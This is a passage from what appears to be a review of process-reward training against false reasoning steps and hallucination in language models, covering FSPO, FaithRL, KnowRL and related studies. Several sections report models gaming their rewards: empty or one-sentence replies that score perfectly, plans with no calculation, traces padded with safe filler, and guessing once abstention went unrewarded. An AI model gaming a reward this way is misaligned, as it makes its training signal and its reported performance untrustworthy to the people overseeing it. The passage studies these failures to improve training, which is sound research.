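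This is a large gain in both traces and answers, although a rubric written for each problem also contains information about how to solve it. It is less clear whether the reward changed the reasoning behind the miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues made the answer-trained model respond without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most probable answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorized many of these answers. A model that still recalls the answer but has learned to write a sound derivation for it would also produce fewer miracle steps. Cutting the trace off early, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did, could show whether the model recalls the answer or derives it.

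Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, derive a step reward from the model's internal activations. Each late layer can be read as a provisional prediction of the next word. Their "reasoning score" for a step is the average distance between these provisional predictions and the final one. They interpret a low score as shallow pattern-matching and an extremely high one as overthinking. A false step can still score high, because the score measures only how much the prediction changes in the late layers.

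They add the score to training in the form

$$\bar r_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the outcome reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and $\Phi(s_t)$ is minus the reasoning score at step $t$, set to zero if the score is too high. With $\gamma = 1$, the added terms cancel in pairs over a whole response and leave only a term for the starting point. Sun and colleagues chose this form because it leaves the best policy unchanged. It also means that, in theory, a lucky response with a false step remains as good as a sound one. The added terms can only change how the model gets to the best policy.

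Two 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained on 2,000 mathematics problems with and without the extra reward. One of them, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, improved from 77.0% to 78.8% on a MATH subset and from 35.9% to 41.4% on the hardest set of GPQA, a science benchmark, but fell from 35.9% to 35.7% on a larger GPQA set. The gains may have come from fewer false steps, but this can't be checked because the paper gives only answer accuracy for these training runs, although its abstract reports reduced hallucination rates.

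### How models exploit a learned step scorer

A scorer that is good at choosing among solutions can still be a bad training target. Unlike a fixed solver, a solver in training learns to produce whatever the scorer overrates. Pan and colleagues point out that this moves the solver's output further and further from the text the scorer was trained on. The scorer's mistakes can also be obvious. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) reproduces a step that a step scorer rated 0.973 out of 1, even though the step requires a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

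In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using step scores as the only reward. They did this once with each of two publicly available scorers. With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one problem in 30.

To find out what the model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained model scored 0.246 on average, the trained model 0.641, and the reworded solutions 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain, which they attribute to style. The other 57% remained, but it can hardly reflect better mathematics in any useful sense, since accuracy stayed near zero.

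The Qwen scorer looks for the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the model got a perfect reward and 0% accuracy by answering every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This is an extreme case of the vaguer trace in the earlier table, since the response contained no reasoning steps to penalize. AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, and a stronger one might have found honest ways to earn reward first.

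Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Stop Summation*, using stronger models to solve easier problems. They trained their own scorer on the labels from Lightman and colleagues and used it to train Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. When they credited each step with the sum of its own and all later rewards, as *DeepSeekMath* did, training collapsed after 25 updates. The scorer gave higher rewards to remarks about how to approach a problem than to attempts to solve it, so the model learned to write plans without doing any calculations.

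Cheng and colleagues then credited each step with the lowest score from that point on, and gave no credit to steps after the lowest-scoring one. Extra steps no longer added reward, and training stayed stable for much longer. At update 270, however, the model began to exploit the scorer again, with replies that were empty or said only something like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". The scorer processes text from left to right, so it rated these replies as harmless openings, without any information about whether a solution would follow.

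Combining step scores with checks of the final answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems helped. On the mathematics-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 53.3% with this mixture, 49.3% with step scores alone and 48.3% with answer checks on every problem. Nearly all of that advantage comes from one benchmark, AMC23, without which the three averages lie between 45.3% and 46.0%. The mixture's advantage was more evenly spread on the other two base models. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so the figure for step scores alone does not reflect the later collapse.

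Other studies have found that how a model exploits the reward depends on how the reward combines step scores. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average step score led the model to write more and more steps, while another design led it to put the whole solution into a single step.

*H²R* (2026) gives zero reward to every wrong answer, however plausible its steps. Without this rule, 34.2% of wrong responses received high process scores. The drawback is that the process reward no longer helps on questions where every response is wrong.

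### From algebra to facts

Models should be able to exploit a scorer in the same ways on factual questions, since an empty trace contains no false facts either. The gains in accuracy are less likely to carry over, because a wrong step in algebra usually affects the answer, while a false fact may not. In the question about Rome and New York, the model could give the wrong founding date for New York without changing its answer, so penalizing the date would not improve it.

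Uesato and colleagues also expect an outcome reward to improve reasoning more in mathematics than elsewhere, because incorrect traces in mathematics typically prevent a right answer. Their scorer trained only on final answers supports this, since it agreed with human labels of the steps more often (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Wen and colleagues' theorem implies that an outcome reward should do less to remove false steps in factual questions, where such steps less often prevent a right answer.

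*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong. Some such errors don't affect the answer. Mang and colleagues give the example of a model that finds −5 instead of 5 in a problem that asks only for the absolute value.

A model can also correct a wrong calculation using the information in the question, but it can't recover a missing fact that way. If it multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54, it has the numbers it needs to fix the error, and learning to multiply correctly helps with many other problems. It can't work out Rome's latitude from the question, and learning it helps only with questions about Rome. Process rewards in mathematics could therefore improve answers by teaching a general skill, while a penalty on false factual claims might teach the model only to avoid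 making them.

The mathematics experiments also provide little evidence about abstention. Uesato and colleagues reduced wrong answers from 14.1% to 2.7% by withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest scores, but they used an outside filter, and the model itself never learned to decline. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines models on difficult science benchmarks, conjectures that answer-only rewards cause the opposite habit, guessing an answer and then checking it. The paper recommends penalizing the process and names a controlled training experiment as the next step. Guessing and checking also works better in mathematics, where a model can substitute its guess back into the equation, than for a fact such as a latitude, which it can check only against its own memory.

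## Penalties checked against a supplied text

Many question-answering datasets pair each question with passages that contain the answer. A verifier can check factual claims against these passages, much as it can check mathematical work against a reference solution. Experiments with this kind of penalty mostly train models on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, for example to work out which of two films had the older director.

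### How FSPO scores each sentence

Li and Ng designed a training method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), to go with their three theorems. FSPO modifies the reward and the advantage in GRPO.

FSPO first splits the trace into sentences. A verifier then gives each sentence the score $s_j$ described earlier: 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. Li and Ng use a published hallucination detector, HHEM-2.1, as the verifier. The reward for the whole response is the answer reward plus the mean sentence score:

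$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

The answer reward is 1 or 0, so the total lies between −1 and 2. GRPO converts these totals into an advantage $A$ for each response in the usual way. FSPO then changes the sign of the advantage for any sentence whose score disagrees with it. Li and Ng write this rule as a list of cases, but it simplifies to

$$\hat A_j = \begin{cases} |A| & \text{if } s_j = 1 \\ -|A| & \text{if } s_j = -1 \\ A & \text{if } s_j = 0 \end{cases}$$

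Suppose the passages give Rome's latitude as 42 degrees and New York's as 41, and the model samples two responses when asked which is farther north. The response with the right answer gets a reward of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so their advantages are +1 and −1.

| Response | Sentence | Score | Advantage of the response | Advantage of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
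| Answers Rome | "New York is at 41 degrees." | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Answers Rome | "Rome is at 47 degrees." | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Answers Rome | "Wait, let me check." | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Answers Rome | "So Rome is farther north." | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Answers New York | "New York is at 41 degrees." | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Answers New York | "Rome is at 39 degrees." | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Answers New York | "Wait, let me check." | 0 | −1 | −1 |
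| Answers New York | "So New York is farther north." | −1 | −1 | −1 |

FSPO corrects a flaw of the simpler penalty, which subtracted a point from the whole response and so made New York's true latitude less likely along with Rome's invented one. With FSPO, the model can also learn from a group of answers that are all wrong, as long as their average sentence scores differ.

Oddly, though, the rule boosts a supported sentence more in a terrible response than in a mediocre one, because $|A|$ depends only on how far the response is from the group average. The rule also doesn't account for whether a sentence helps to answer the question, so a model could collect boosts just by restating facts from the passages.

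### FSPO's results

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 multi-hop questions scored this way, mixed with about 8,500 mathematics problems where only the answer was rewarded. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy before and after training. The first three benchmarks are meant to measure hallucination, and GSM8K is the set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | GSM8K |
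|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.2 → 58.4 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 65.2 → 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 73.2 → 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7 → 67.1 | 26.4 → 41.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 77.5 → 86.2 |

These are large gains, but they include everything the models learned in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Base gained 24 points on GSM8K, although FSPO scored no sentences in the mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning could have produced some of the other gains too.

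The largest gain is also on the benchmark that has the least to do with fabricated answers. In HaluEval-QA, the model sees a question and two candidate answers, one of them hallucinated, and has to pick the correct one. It doesn't write an answer, so it can't fabricate one. Random guessing would score 50%, so Qwen2.5-7B-Base started out no better than chance. Some of the reasoning models that Li and Ng tested scored far lower, down to 11.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Ignorance alone can't explain a score that low, so the model must either prefer the hallucinated answers or often fail to give a valid choice. In the second case, a higher score could mean that a model has learned to follow the instructions.

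TruthfulQA and HalluQA are more relevant because the model writes its own answers, and a judge model labels each one truthful or not. Li and Ng don't report how often the model abstains. If the judges accept "I don't know" as truthful, some of the gain could come from the model abstaining more often.

Measuring what the sentence scores contributed requires comparing FSPO with a model trained on the same data with the answer reward alone. Li and Ng ran this comparison with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, but they show the results only as curves for HaluEval-QA and one mathematics benchmark. They say FSPO clearly outperformed GRPO on both as training went on. It also beat a version that added the mean sentence score to the reward but never changed the sign of an advantage. They give no final numbers for either comparison, no repeated runs, and no GRPO results on TruthfulQA or HalluQA. They still claim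 in the abstract of the published version that FSPO effectively reduces hallucinations.

Another experiment in the same paper varied the number of multi-hop questions from 1,000 to 8,000. HaluEval-QA accuracy improved only up to 2,000 questions, and results with 4,000 or 8,000 were mediocre. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that penalizing false claims teaches a general habit of not inventing things, because more of the same training should not weaken the habit. The extra questions may, however, have changed the balance with mathematics for the worse.

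The prompt templates for FSPO contain the question but not the passages, so apparently only the verifier received them and the model had to recall the facts, as in KnowRL. The model could therefore have learned some facts about the training questions from its scores, in addition to any general habit.

### FaithRL and the padding problem

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* describes FaithRL, a method that gives the passage to both the model and the verifier. The researchers tested it on three small models, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek had already trained the last of these to imitate R1's traces. The researchers trained each model on 8,000 multi-hop questions and again used HHEM-2.1 as the verifier.

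If the answer is wrong, FaithRL gives every token in the response a reward of −1, even in sentences that the passage supports. If the answer is right, it gives +1 to the answer and to each supported sentence, and −1 to each unsupported sentence. A token's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all tokens in the group.

In the Rome example, "New York is at 41 degrees" would therefore no longer be rewarded in the response with the wrong answer. The disadvantage, as with *H²R* in mathematics, is that the model learns nothing from a group in which all the answers are wrong. FaithRL also has no neutral score, so an invented detail that the passage neither supports nor contradicts loses a full point, whereas FSPO would not penalize it.

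Even with the condition on the answer, the sentence rewards led the models to pad their traces. In one trace the researchers reproduce, the distilled model is asked whether *Wild City* or *Codine* had the director who was born earlier. The trace repeatedly paraphrases the statement that Ringo Lam directed the first film and Henri Colpi the second, and that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentions Lam's birth date once and gives the dates of Colpi's life as the period when he was active. Nearly every sentence is safe, but the trace never compares the two directors' birth dates, which the question requires.

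The researchers added two penalties to stop this padding. One reduces the reward for repeated strings of words. The other uses an embedding model to find the earlier sentence closest in meaning to each new one. If their similarity is above 0.9, the new sentence loses 0.2 for each paraphrase of that earlier sentence so far, including itself, so the first paraphrase earns 0.8 and the fifth earns nothing. The similarity penalty applied to 15.5% of cases with the distilled model and about 10% with Qwen3-1.7B.

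FaithRL's other addition is resampling. When the verifier finds an unsupported sentence, the model goes back to the last supported sentence and writes a new continuation from there. Both versions go into the group. For example, if the trace is "New York is at 41 degrees. Rome is at 47 degrees" and the second sentence is unsupported, the model keeps the first and gets another attempt at the second. It can use the passage but still has to produce the right figure itself.

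In the distilled model, 61% of the new continuations still contained an unsupported claim, compared with 88% of the originals. But the new continuation earned a higher reward than the original 83% of the time, and GRPO needs such differences in reward to learn.

### Whether the answers became more grounded

The researchers compared the methods on five sets of questions with supplied passages. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, judged groundedness, meaning whether the passage supported each answer. They measured accuracy by each answer's word overlap with the reference answer. Each cell below gives groundedness first and accuracy second, averaged over the five sets.

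| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.20 / 44.87 | 81.32 / 60.21 | 90.12 / 69.25 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 77.29 / 38.71 | 80.00 / 63.73 | 81.80 / 69.90 |
| FSPO | 69.50 / 54.17 | 81.69 / 61.54 | 90.18 / 69.45 |
| FaithRL | 79.77 / 62.28 | 83.54 / 65.08 | 91.46 / 73.69 |
| FaithRL without resampling | 67.19 / 54.31 | not reported | not reported |
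| FaithRL with Qwen3-8B as verifier | 76.40 / 60.49 | 76.05 / 62.09 | 83.36 / 67.36 |

Compared with the outcome reward (GRPO), FSPO made answers 8.4 points more grounded on Qwen3-1.7B but 7.8 points less grounded on the distilled model. Anyone claiming that trace penalties generally reduce unsupported answers has to account for the second result, which comes from the same researchers, data and judge as the first.

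On Qwen3-1.7B, FSPO and FaithRL beat GRPO mostly because GRPO lowered the model's groundedness. FSPO left groundedness almost unchanged, and FaithRL raised it by only 1.3 points. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, without any trace penalty, gave a groundedness score of 91.05, and imitating a larger model gave 91.25, both close to FaithRL's 91.46.

The GRPO baseline itself may be unreliable. Qwen3-1.7B's responses averaged 1,805 tokens during GRPO training, and the researchers cut responses off at 2,048, so many probably reached the limit before giving an answer. If the trained model ran into a similar limit in the evaluation, the judge would have counted missing answers as a loss of groundedness. GRPO also lowered the distilled model's accuracy from 44.87 to 38.71, which is strange for a method that rewards accuracy. The answers may have become longer, since extra words reduce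 the overlap score even when the answer is right.

Abstention is unlikely to explain FaithRL's gains, and is less of a worry here than in Li and Ng's experiments. The judge had a separate grade for responses that didn't attempt an answer, and the score is the share of responses it considered grounded, so a model that abstained more often should have scored lower.

### How much of the gain comes from resampling

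Resampling contributed most to FaithRL's groundedness on the distilled model. Without it, groundedness fell from 79.77 to 67.19, about one point above the untrained model and ten below GRPO. Removing the penalty for repeated strings reduced groundedness to 74.09, and removing the similarity penalty reduced it only to 77.88. Without resampling, sentence rewards hardly improved groundedness even with both protections against padding, although accuracy was much higher than under GRPO.

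This comparison might not be fair, because resampling also produces extra responses. FaithRL starts with 8 responses per question and ends with 16. The researchers gave GRPO and FSPO 16 responses to match, but they don't say how many the version without resampling got. If it had only 8, it learned from half as many responses per question.

Another of their experiments suggests that the number of responses can't explain most of the drop. They resampled after an unsupported sentence but did not fill up the group to 16. With the distilled model, resampling occurred about 17% of the time, so this version would have used between 9 and 10 responses per question. Using fewer responses while keeping resampling lowered groundedness by about 2.4 points, to 77.41, compared with a 12.6-point drop when resampling was removed.

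It is unclear whether the sentence rewards improved groundedness beyond what resampling achieved, because the researchers never tested resampling with the answer reward alone. In that version, the verifier would still decide where the model tries again, but no sentence would lose reward for being unsupported. If it matched FaithRL, the improvement would come from better examples to learn from, and the trace penalty would be unnecessary.

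### The choice of verifier

FaithRL's results depend heavily on the verifier, as the last row of the table shows. When the researchers replaced HHEM-2.1 with the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B, FaithRL left both Qwen models less grounded than before training. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 90.12 to 83.36. On the other two models, this version of FaithRL also scored lower than GRPO.

To measure HHEM-2.1's accuracy, the researchers had annotators check 200 responses by the distilled model, sentence by sentence. They report 86% precision and 83% recall. If these figures refer to unsupported sentences, about one in seven of the sentences HHEM-2.1 flagged was supported, and it missed about one in six unsupported sentences.

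Pham, Le and Luu (2026) tested verifiers on harder cases in *GRACE*. They collected reasoning traces from ten models and had people label each step in 437 of them as supported by the context or not. They chose traces on which automatic judges disagreed. Qwen3-8B got an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 49.6% on these steps, and the best model tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro, got 81.5%. The set is harder than typical training data, but Qwen3-8B's low score fits its poor performance as FaithRL's verifier.

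By the same labels, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. According to Wen and colleagues' theorem, a success rate that high would weaken the outcome reward's pressure against flawed traces, though the rate could be quite different in an ordinary sample.

### How training changes the traces

The FaithRL paper claims that GRPO makes answers more grounded but traces less grounded. The researchers used NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, to track both while training the distilled model. Under GRPO the answers improved, but the share of traces with no unsupported sentence fell. Under FaithRL both reached higher levels.

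This measure of traces depends on their length. If each sentence has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a trace of 10 sentences has about a 60% chance of containing no unsupported claims, but a trace of 30 sentences has only about a 21% chance. If GRPO made the traces longer, the measure could fall even if the sentences were just as reliable as before.

Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over the steps of each trace. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO, once with an answer reward alone and once with an added reward for grounded steps. They scored the steps with a Qwen3 model they had fine-tuned on labels from their benchmark's training set. They tested the trained models on multi-hop questions and on logic questions from exams, and used two large models to judge the traces.

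| Model | Training | Trace groundedness (Qwen judge / Gemma judge) | Answer score, multi-hop | Answer score, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 67.7 / 68.2 | 17.7 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer reward | 63.6 / 64.8 | 39.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer and step rewards | 74.6 / 74.1 | 40.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 77.3 / 74.3 | 49.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer reward | 77.7 / 75.6 | 53.8 | 70.2 |
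| Qwen3-4B | Answer and step rewards | 78.7 / 76.2 | 55.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 78.3 / 78.4 | 53.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer reward | 76.1 / 77.5 | 60.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer and step rewards | 79.1 / 79.8 | 63.5 | 73.9 |

The answer reward made the smallest and largest models' traces less grounded and the middle model's traces slightly more grounded. So the harm that FaithRL describes also occurs elsewhere, but outcome rewards don't reliably cause it.

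Adding the step reward improved every score at every size, which is the most consistent result in favour of scoring steps against a text. But larger gains in the traces did not reliably come with larger gains in the answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained about ten points in trace groundedness and only one point on multi-hop answers, while the 8-billion-parameter model gained less than three points in groundedness and 3.3 on multi-hop answers. If better traces were causing better answers, one would expect the model whose traces improved most to gain more than one point on answers, though models of different sizes may differ in how much they rely on their traces.

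The agreement between the two judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Pham and colleagues built the training labels for their step scorer from the verdicts of three models, including the same Qwen judge and another Gemma model. The step reward therefore trained the models to get good verdicts from judges much like those that later graded them. The answer scores measure overlap with the reference answer, so they don't distinguish an invented answer from one that is wrong for other reasons.

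### Shorter traces and a separate judge

FaithRL used HHEM-2.1 to supply the training rewards and a different model, Qwen3-32B, to judge the finished traces. On NewsQA questions that the distilled model answered correctly, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.03% before training to 7.52% after FaithRL. On questions it got wrong, the share fell from 40.64% to 13.87%. Qwen3-1.7B improved less, from 8.26% to 5.40% on correct answers, partly because it had less room to improve.

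If the model had merely learned to write false sentences that HHEM-2.1 accepts, the second judge, Qwen3-32B, should have flagged many of them. That explanation is therefore unlikely, unless the two judges miss the same errors. The second judge's results don't show whether the model corrected its false claims or just stopped making them.

Padding could also have lowered these percentages, since adding safe filler reduces the share of false sentences. To check, the researchers identified the sentences that mattered most for each answer. They removed sentences one at a time to find the one whose removal made the answer least predictable to the model, then repeated this backwards through the trace. Among these key sentences, the unsupported share in correct responses fell from 19.28% to 5.04% for the distilled model, which rules out padding as the main explanation.

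FaithRL's traces were also much shorter than GRPO's. During training, the distilled model generated an average of 337 tokens per response under FaithRL and 1,027 under GRPO. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 231 under FaithRL and 1,805 under GRPO. Resampled responses reuse their opening sentences, which saves some tokens, but this happened too rarely to explain much of the difference.

The traces may have become shorter because the models learned to leave out the sentences where they tended to go wrong, or because they stopped writing unnecessary text. Accuracy rose, so the models did not drop anything they needed to answer. But with the passage in the prompt, a model may be able to find the answer with very little written reasoning. A short trace that quotes two relevant sentences would then get a high score whether or not the model used those sentences to reach its answer.

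The published figures aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart. The researchers compare unsupported sentences before and after FaithRL, but not for GRPO, and they compare length between FaithRL and GRPO, but not with the untrained model. Readers therefore can't work out how many supported and unsupported claims an average trace contained before and after training. Counting the claims in each trace, as suggested for the four-arm experiment, would at least show how much of the drop came from traces making fewer claims.

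### Questions built from false steps

The FaithRL researchers ran one test that goes beyond the text of the trace. They collected NewsQA responses in which the model gave the right answer after an unsupported statement. They then gave GPT-5.2 the article, the original question and the trace with the false step marked, and asked it to write five new questions that would lead the model into the same mistake. For instance, if the model had misread which of two officials made a statement, a new question might ask about something else that official said.

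This resembles the earlier proposal to ask whether Rome is north of a series of cities. The untrained distilled model failed 59.48% of the new questions, and Qwen3-1.7B failed 48.75%. The researchers conclude that false steps are harmful even when the answer happens to be right.

These rates are weak evidence of how harmful the steps were, because the test selects for failure. The model answered each of the five candidate questions five times, and the researchers kept only the question with the most errors. If a model reliably failed 16% of such questions, whatever their origin, it would fail at least one of five in 58% of cases. The researchers also instructed GPT-5.2 to add another distraction and to require at least two steps to find the right answer. To show that the false step caused the errors, they would have needed equally difficult questions based on supported steps.

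The comparison between training methods is more useful because all were tested on the same questions. The table shows answer groundedness on ordinary NewsQA questions and on questions built from false steps.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ordinary | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, built from false steps | Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | Qwen3-1.7B, built from false steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.40 | 40.52 | 92.00 | 52.25 |
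| GRPO, answer reward only | 74.32 | 52.94 | 81.68 | 62.16 |
| FSPO | 66.52 | 44.45 | 91.74 | 54.26 |
| FaithRL | 80.84 | 65.54 | 93.16 | 68.10 |

The researchers picked the new questions because the untrained models answered them wrongly, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Any training that changed a model's mistakes would probably have raised its score, so the improvement over the first row overstates the benefit of every method.

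FaithRL did best on both models, but GRPO beat FSPO on both, even on Qwen3-1.7B, where FSPO had been ten points ahead on ordinary questions. GRPO puts no penalty on the trace, while FSPO penalizes every contradicted sentence. If models failed these questions because false steps went unpunished, GRPO should not have beaten FSPO.

On the harder questions, FaithRL's lead over GRPO grew from 6.5 points to 12.6 with the distilled model but shrank from 11.5 points to 5.9 with Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers emphasize that the lead grew, and they take this as evidence that outcome rewards leave the false beliefs in place.

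### A second test of FSPO

The FaithRL researchers also tested the trained versions of the distilled model on two of Li and Ng's three hallucination benchmarks. They had changed FSPO's training prompt to include the passages, so this is not an exact replication. On HaluEval-QA, the untrained model scored 45.90%, FSPO 48.92%, FaithRL 50.10% and GRPO 50.90%. All four scores are close to random guessing, and GRPO, which has no trace penalty, did best. No method produced a gain close to the jump from 48% to 83%, though this model was much smaller.

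Results on TruthfulQA were more favourable. GRPO scored 33.29%, slightly below the untrained model's 34.59%, while FSPO scored 37.10% and FaithRL 39.71%. The benchmark has 817 questions, so FSPO's lead over GRPO amounts to about 31 answers and FaithRL's to about 52. The highest score, 41.14%, came from a model trained to imitate a larger one, with no penalty for false steps.

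## Penalties for false recall without a supplied text

Without a passage to copy from, a model has to recall a fact, leave it out or decline to answer. It may then give fewer wrong answers only because it declines more often.

### How KnowRL scores a trace

Ren and colleagues' KnowRL adds a trace reward to GRPO. GPT-4o-mini splits each trace into atomic facts (short statements that each make one claim) and checks them against Wikipedia text that the researchers matched to the question. The model being trained does not see this text. The trace reward is the share of facts that the text supports, or zero if the trace contains no facts. The response also earns 2 for a right answer, 1 for abstaining or −1 for a wrong answer, plus 1 for correct formatting or −1 for incorrect formatting.

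The table shows the total for six correctly formatted responses.

| Response | Format | Answer | Trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every fact supported | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Right answer, no fact supported | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Abstains, every fact supported | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Abstains, states no facts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, every fact supported | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, no fact supported | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

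Each false claim lowers the share of claims in the trace that are supported, so rewarding that share also penalizes false claims. An empty trace scores no higher than an entirely false one, which removes the incentive for the empty replies that models learned to give in the mathematics experiments. But a trace containing only one safe claim, such as "Rome is in Italy", earns the full point.

The answer reward gives the model a much stronger incentive, which is to abstain. Even the worst abstention in the table earns more than the best wrong answer. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the expected answer reward for a guess is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$. This exceeds the 1 point for abstaining only when $p$ is above 2/3.

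### The ablation

Ren and colleagues tested the parts of the reward separately on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. This ablation is the closest to a direct test of the causal hypothesis on recalled facts. It resembles the four-arm design described earlier, but without the control penalty. They tested each version on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short, difficult factual questions, and 300 from its Chinese counterpart. The percentages of right answers below are 100 minus the percentages of wrong answers and abstentions.

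| Reward | SimpleQA: right / wrong / abstained | ChineseSimpleQA: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.67 / 78.00 / 20.33 | 6.00 / 68.33 / 25.67 |
| Format only | 2.00 / 74.00 / 24.00 | 5.67 / 74.33 / 20.00 |
| Format and trace | 2.00 / 80.67 / 17.33 | 7.33 / 75.33 / 17.33 |
| Format and answer | 2.00 / 60.67 / 37.33 | 4.00 / 41.00 / 55.00 |
| All three (KnowRL) | 1.67 / 57.67 / 40.67 | 6.67 / 58.33 / 35.00 |
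| All three, with −1 for abstaining | 1.00 / 78.67 / 20.33 | 7.00 / 84.33 / 8.67 |

Without the answer reward, adding the trace reward to the format reward raised the share of wrong answers from 74.00% to 80.67% on SimpleQA and left it about the same on ChineseSimpleQA. The answer reward reduced wrong answers on both benchmarks. Adding the trace reward to the answer reward lowered them by another 3 percentage points on SimpleQA but raised them by 17 points on ChineseSimpleQA.

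With 300 questions per benchmark, the smaller differences mean little. For two rates near 60%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{300} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{300}} = 0.04$$

or about 4 points. The 3-point improvement is therefore well within chance, and the increase of nearly 7 points with the trace reward alone could also be chance. The 17-point difference is over four standard errors, too large to blame on the choice of questions. However, this calculation ignores differences between training runs, and each row of the ablation comes from a single run. The full reward gave between 58% and 62% wrong answers on ChineseSimpleQA in four other runs, three with different training algorithms and one with a different verifier. The result that most needs repeating is therefore the 41.00% without the trace reward.

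The trace reward might have failed here because it didn't make the traces more accurate. Ren and colleagues show that the facts in the traces became more accurate under the full reward, but they don't report trace accuracy for the trace reward alone. The trace reward might also have discouraged abstaining, since a model that recalls nothing and admits it gets no trace reward.

They do see a benefit from the trace reward on the reasoning benchmarks GPQA and AIME 2025. Combining the format and trace rewards gave the best GPQA score in the ablation, 47.47%, compared with 39.39% for the format reward alone, and they conclude that the trace reward encourages reasoning based on verifiable knowledge. That lead is 16 questions out of 198. When the answer reward was also present, adding the trace reward lowered GPQA from 38.89% to 36.87% and AIME from 40.00% to 33.33%.

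### Five right answers out of 300

In KnowRL's main result, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 20.3 points, from 78.00% before training to 57.67% after. Abstentions rose by the same amount, and the number of correct answers stayed at five out of 300.

Ren and colleagues report the abstentions and interpret them as the model learning its knowledge boundary, meaning the difference between what it knows and what it doesn't. They say that supervising the thinking process teaches this. Responses also became much shorter during training, which they attribute to the model no longer inventing long justifications for things it doesn't know. This is plausible, and most users would prefer "I don't know" to an invented answer. But the ablation indicates that the abstentions come mainly from the answer reward, which directly rewards abstaining. Abstentions on SimpleQA had already reached 37.33% without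 any trace reward.

The last row of the ablation is closest to the original proposal, because abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, as under an ordinary outcome reward, and false claims in the trace still lower the reward. After training, 78.67% of answers on SimpleQA were wrong, about the same as before, and on ChineseSimpleQA the share rose from 68.33% to 84.33%. Abstentions increased early in training and then dropped as the model learned to guess. Ren and colleagues call this reward hacking and conclude that rewarding abstention is essential. The trace penalty didn't stop the guessing, but it may have prevented a larger increase in wrong answers, because they did not train a model with the same answer reward and no trace reward for comparison.

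### Rewarding abstention without reading the trace

If abstention explains KnowRL's result, a reward that ignores the trace and favors abstaining over answering wrongly should produce the same result. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a reward, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The paper compared it with a binary reward that also gives −1 for abstaining. The models were trained with GRPO on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and tested on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. The table gives averages over the four sets when the models had no retrieved text. Again, the remaining responses are abstentions.

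| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
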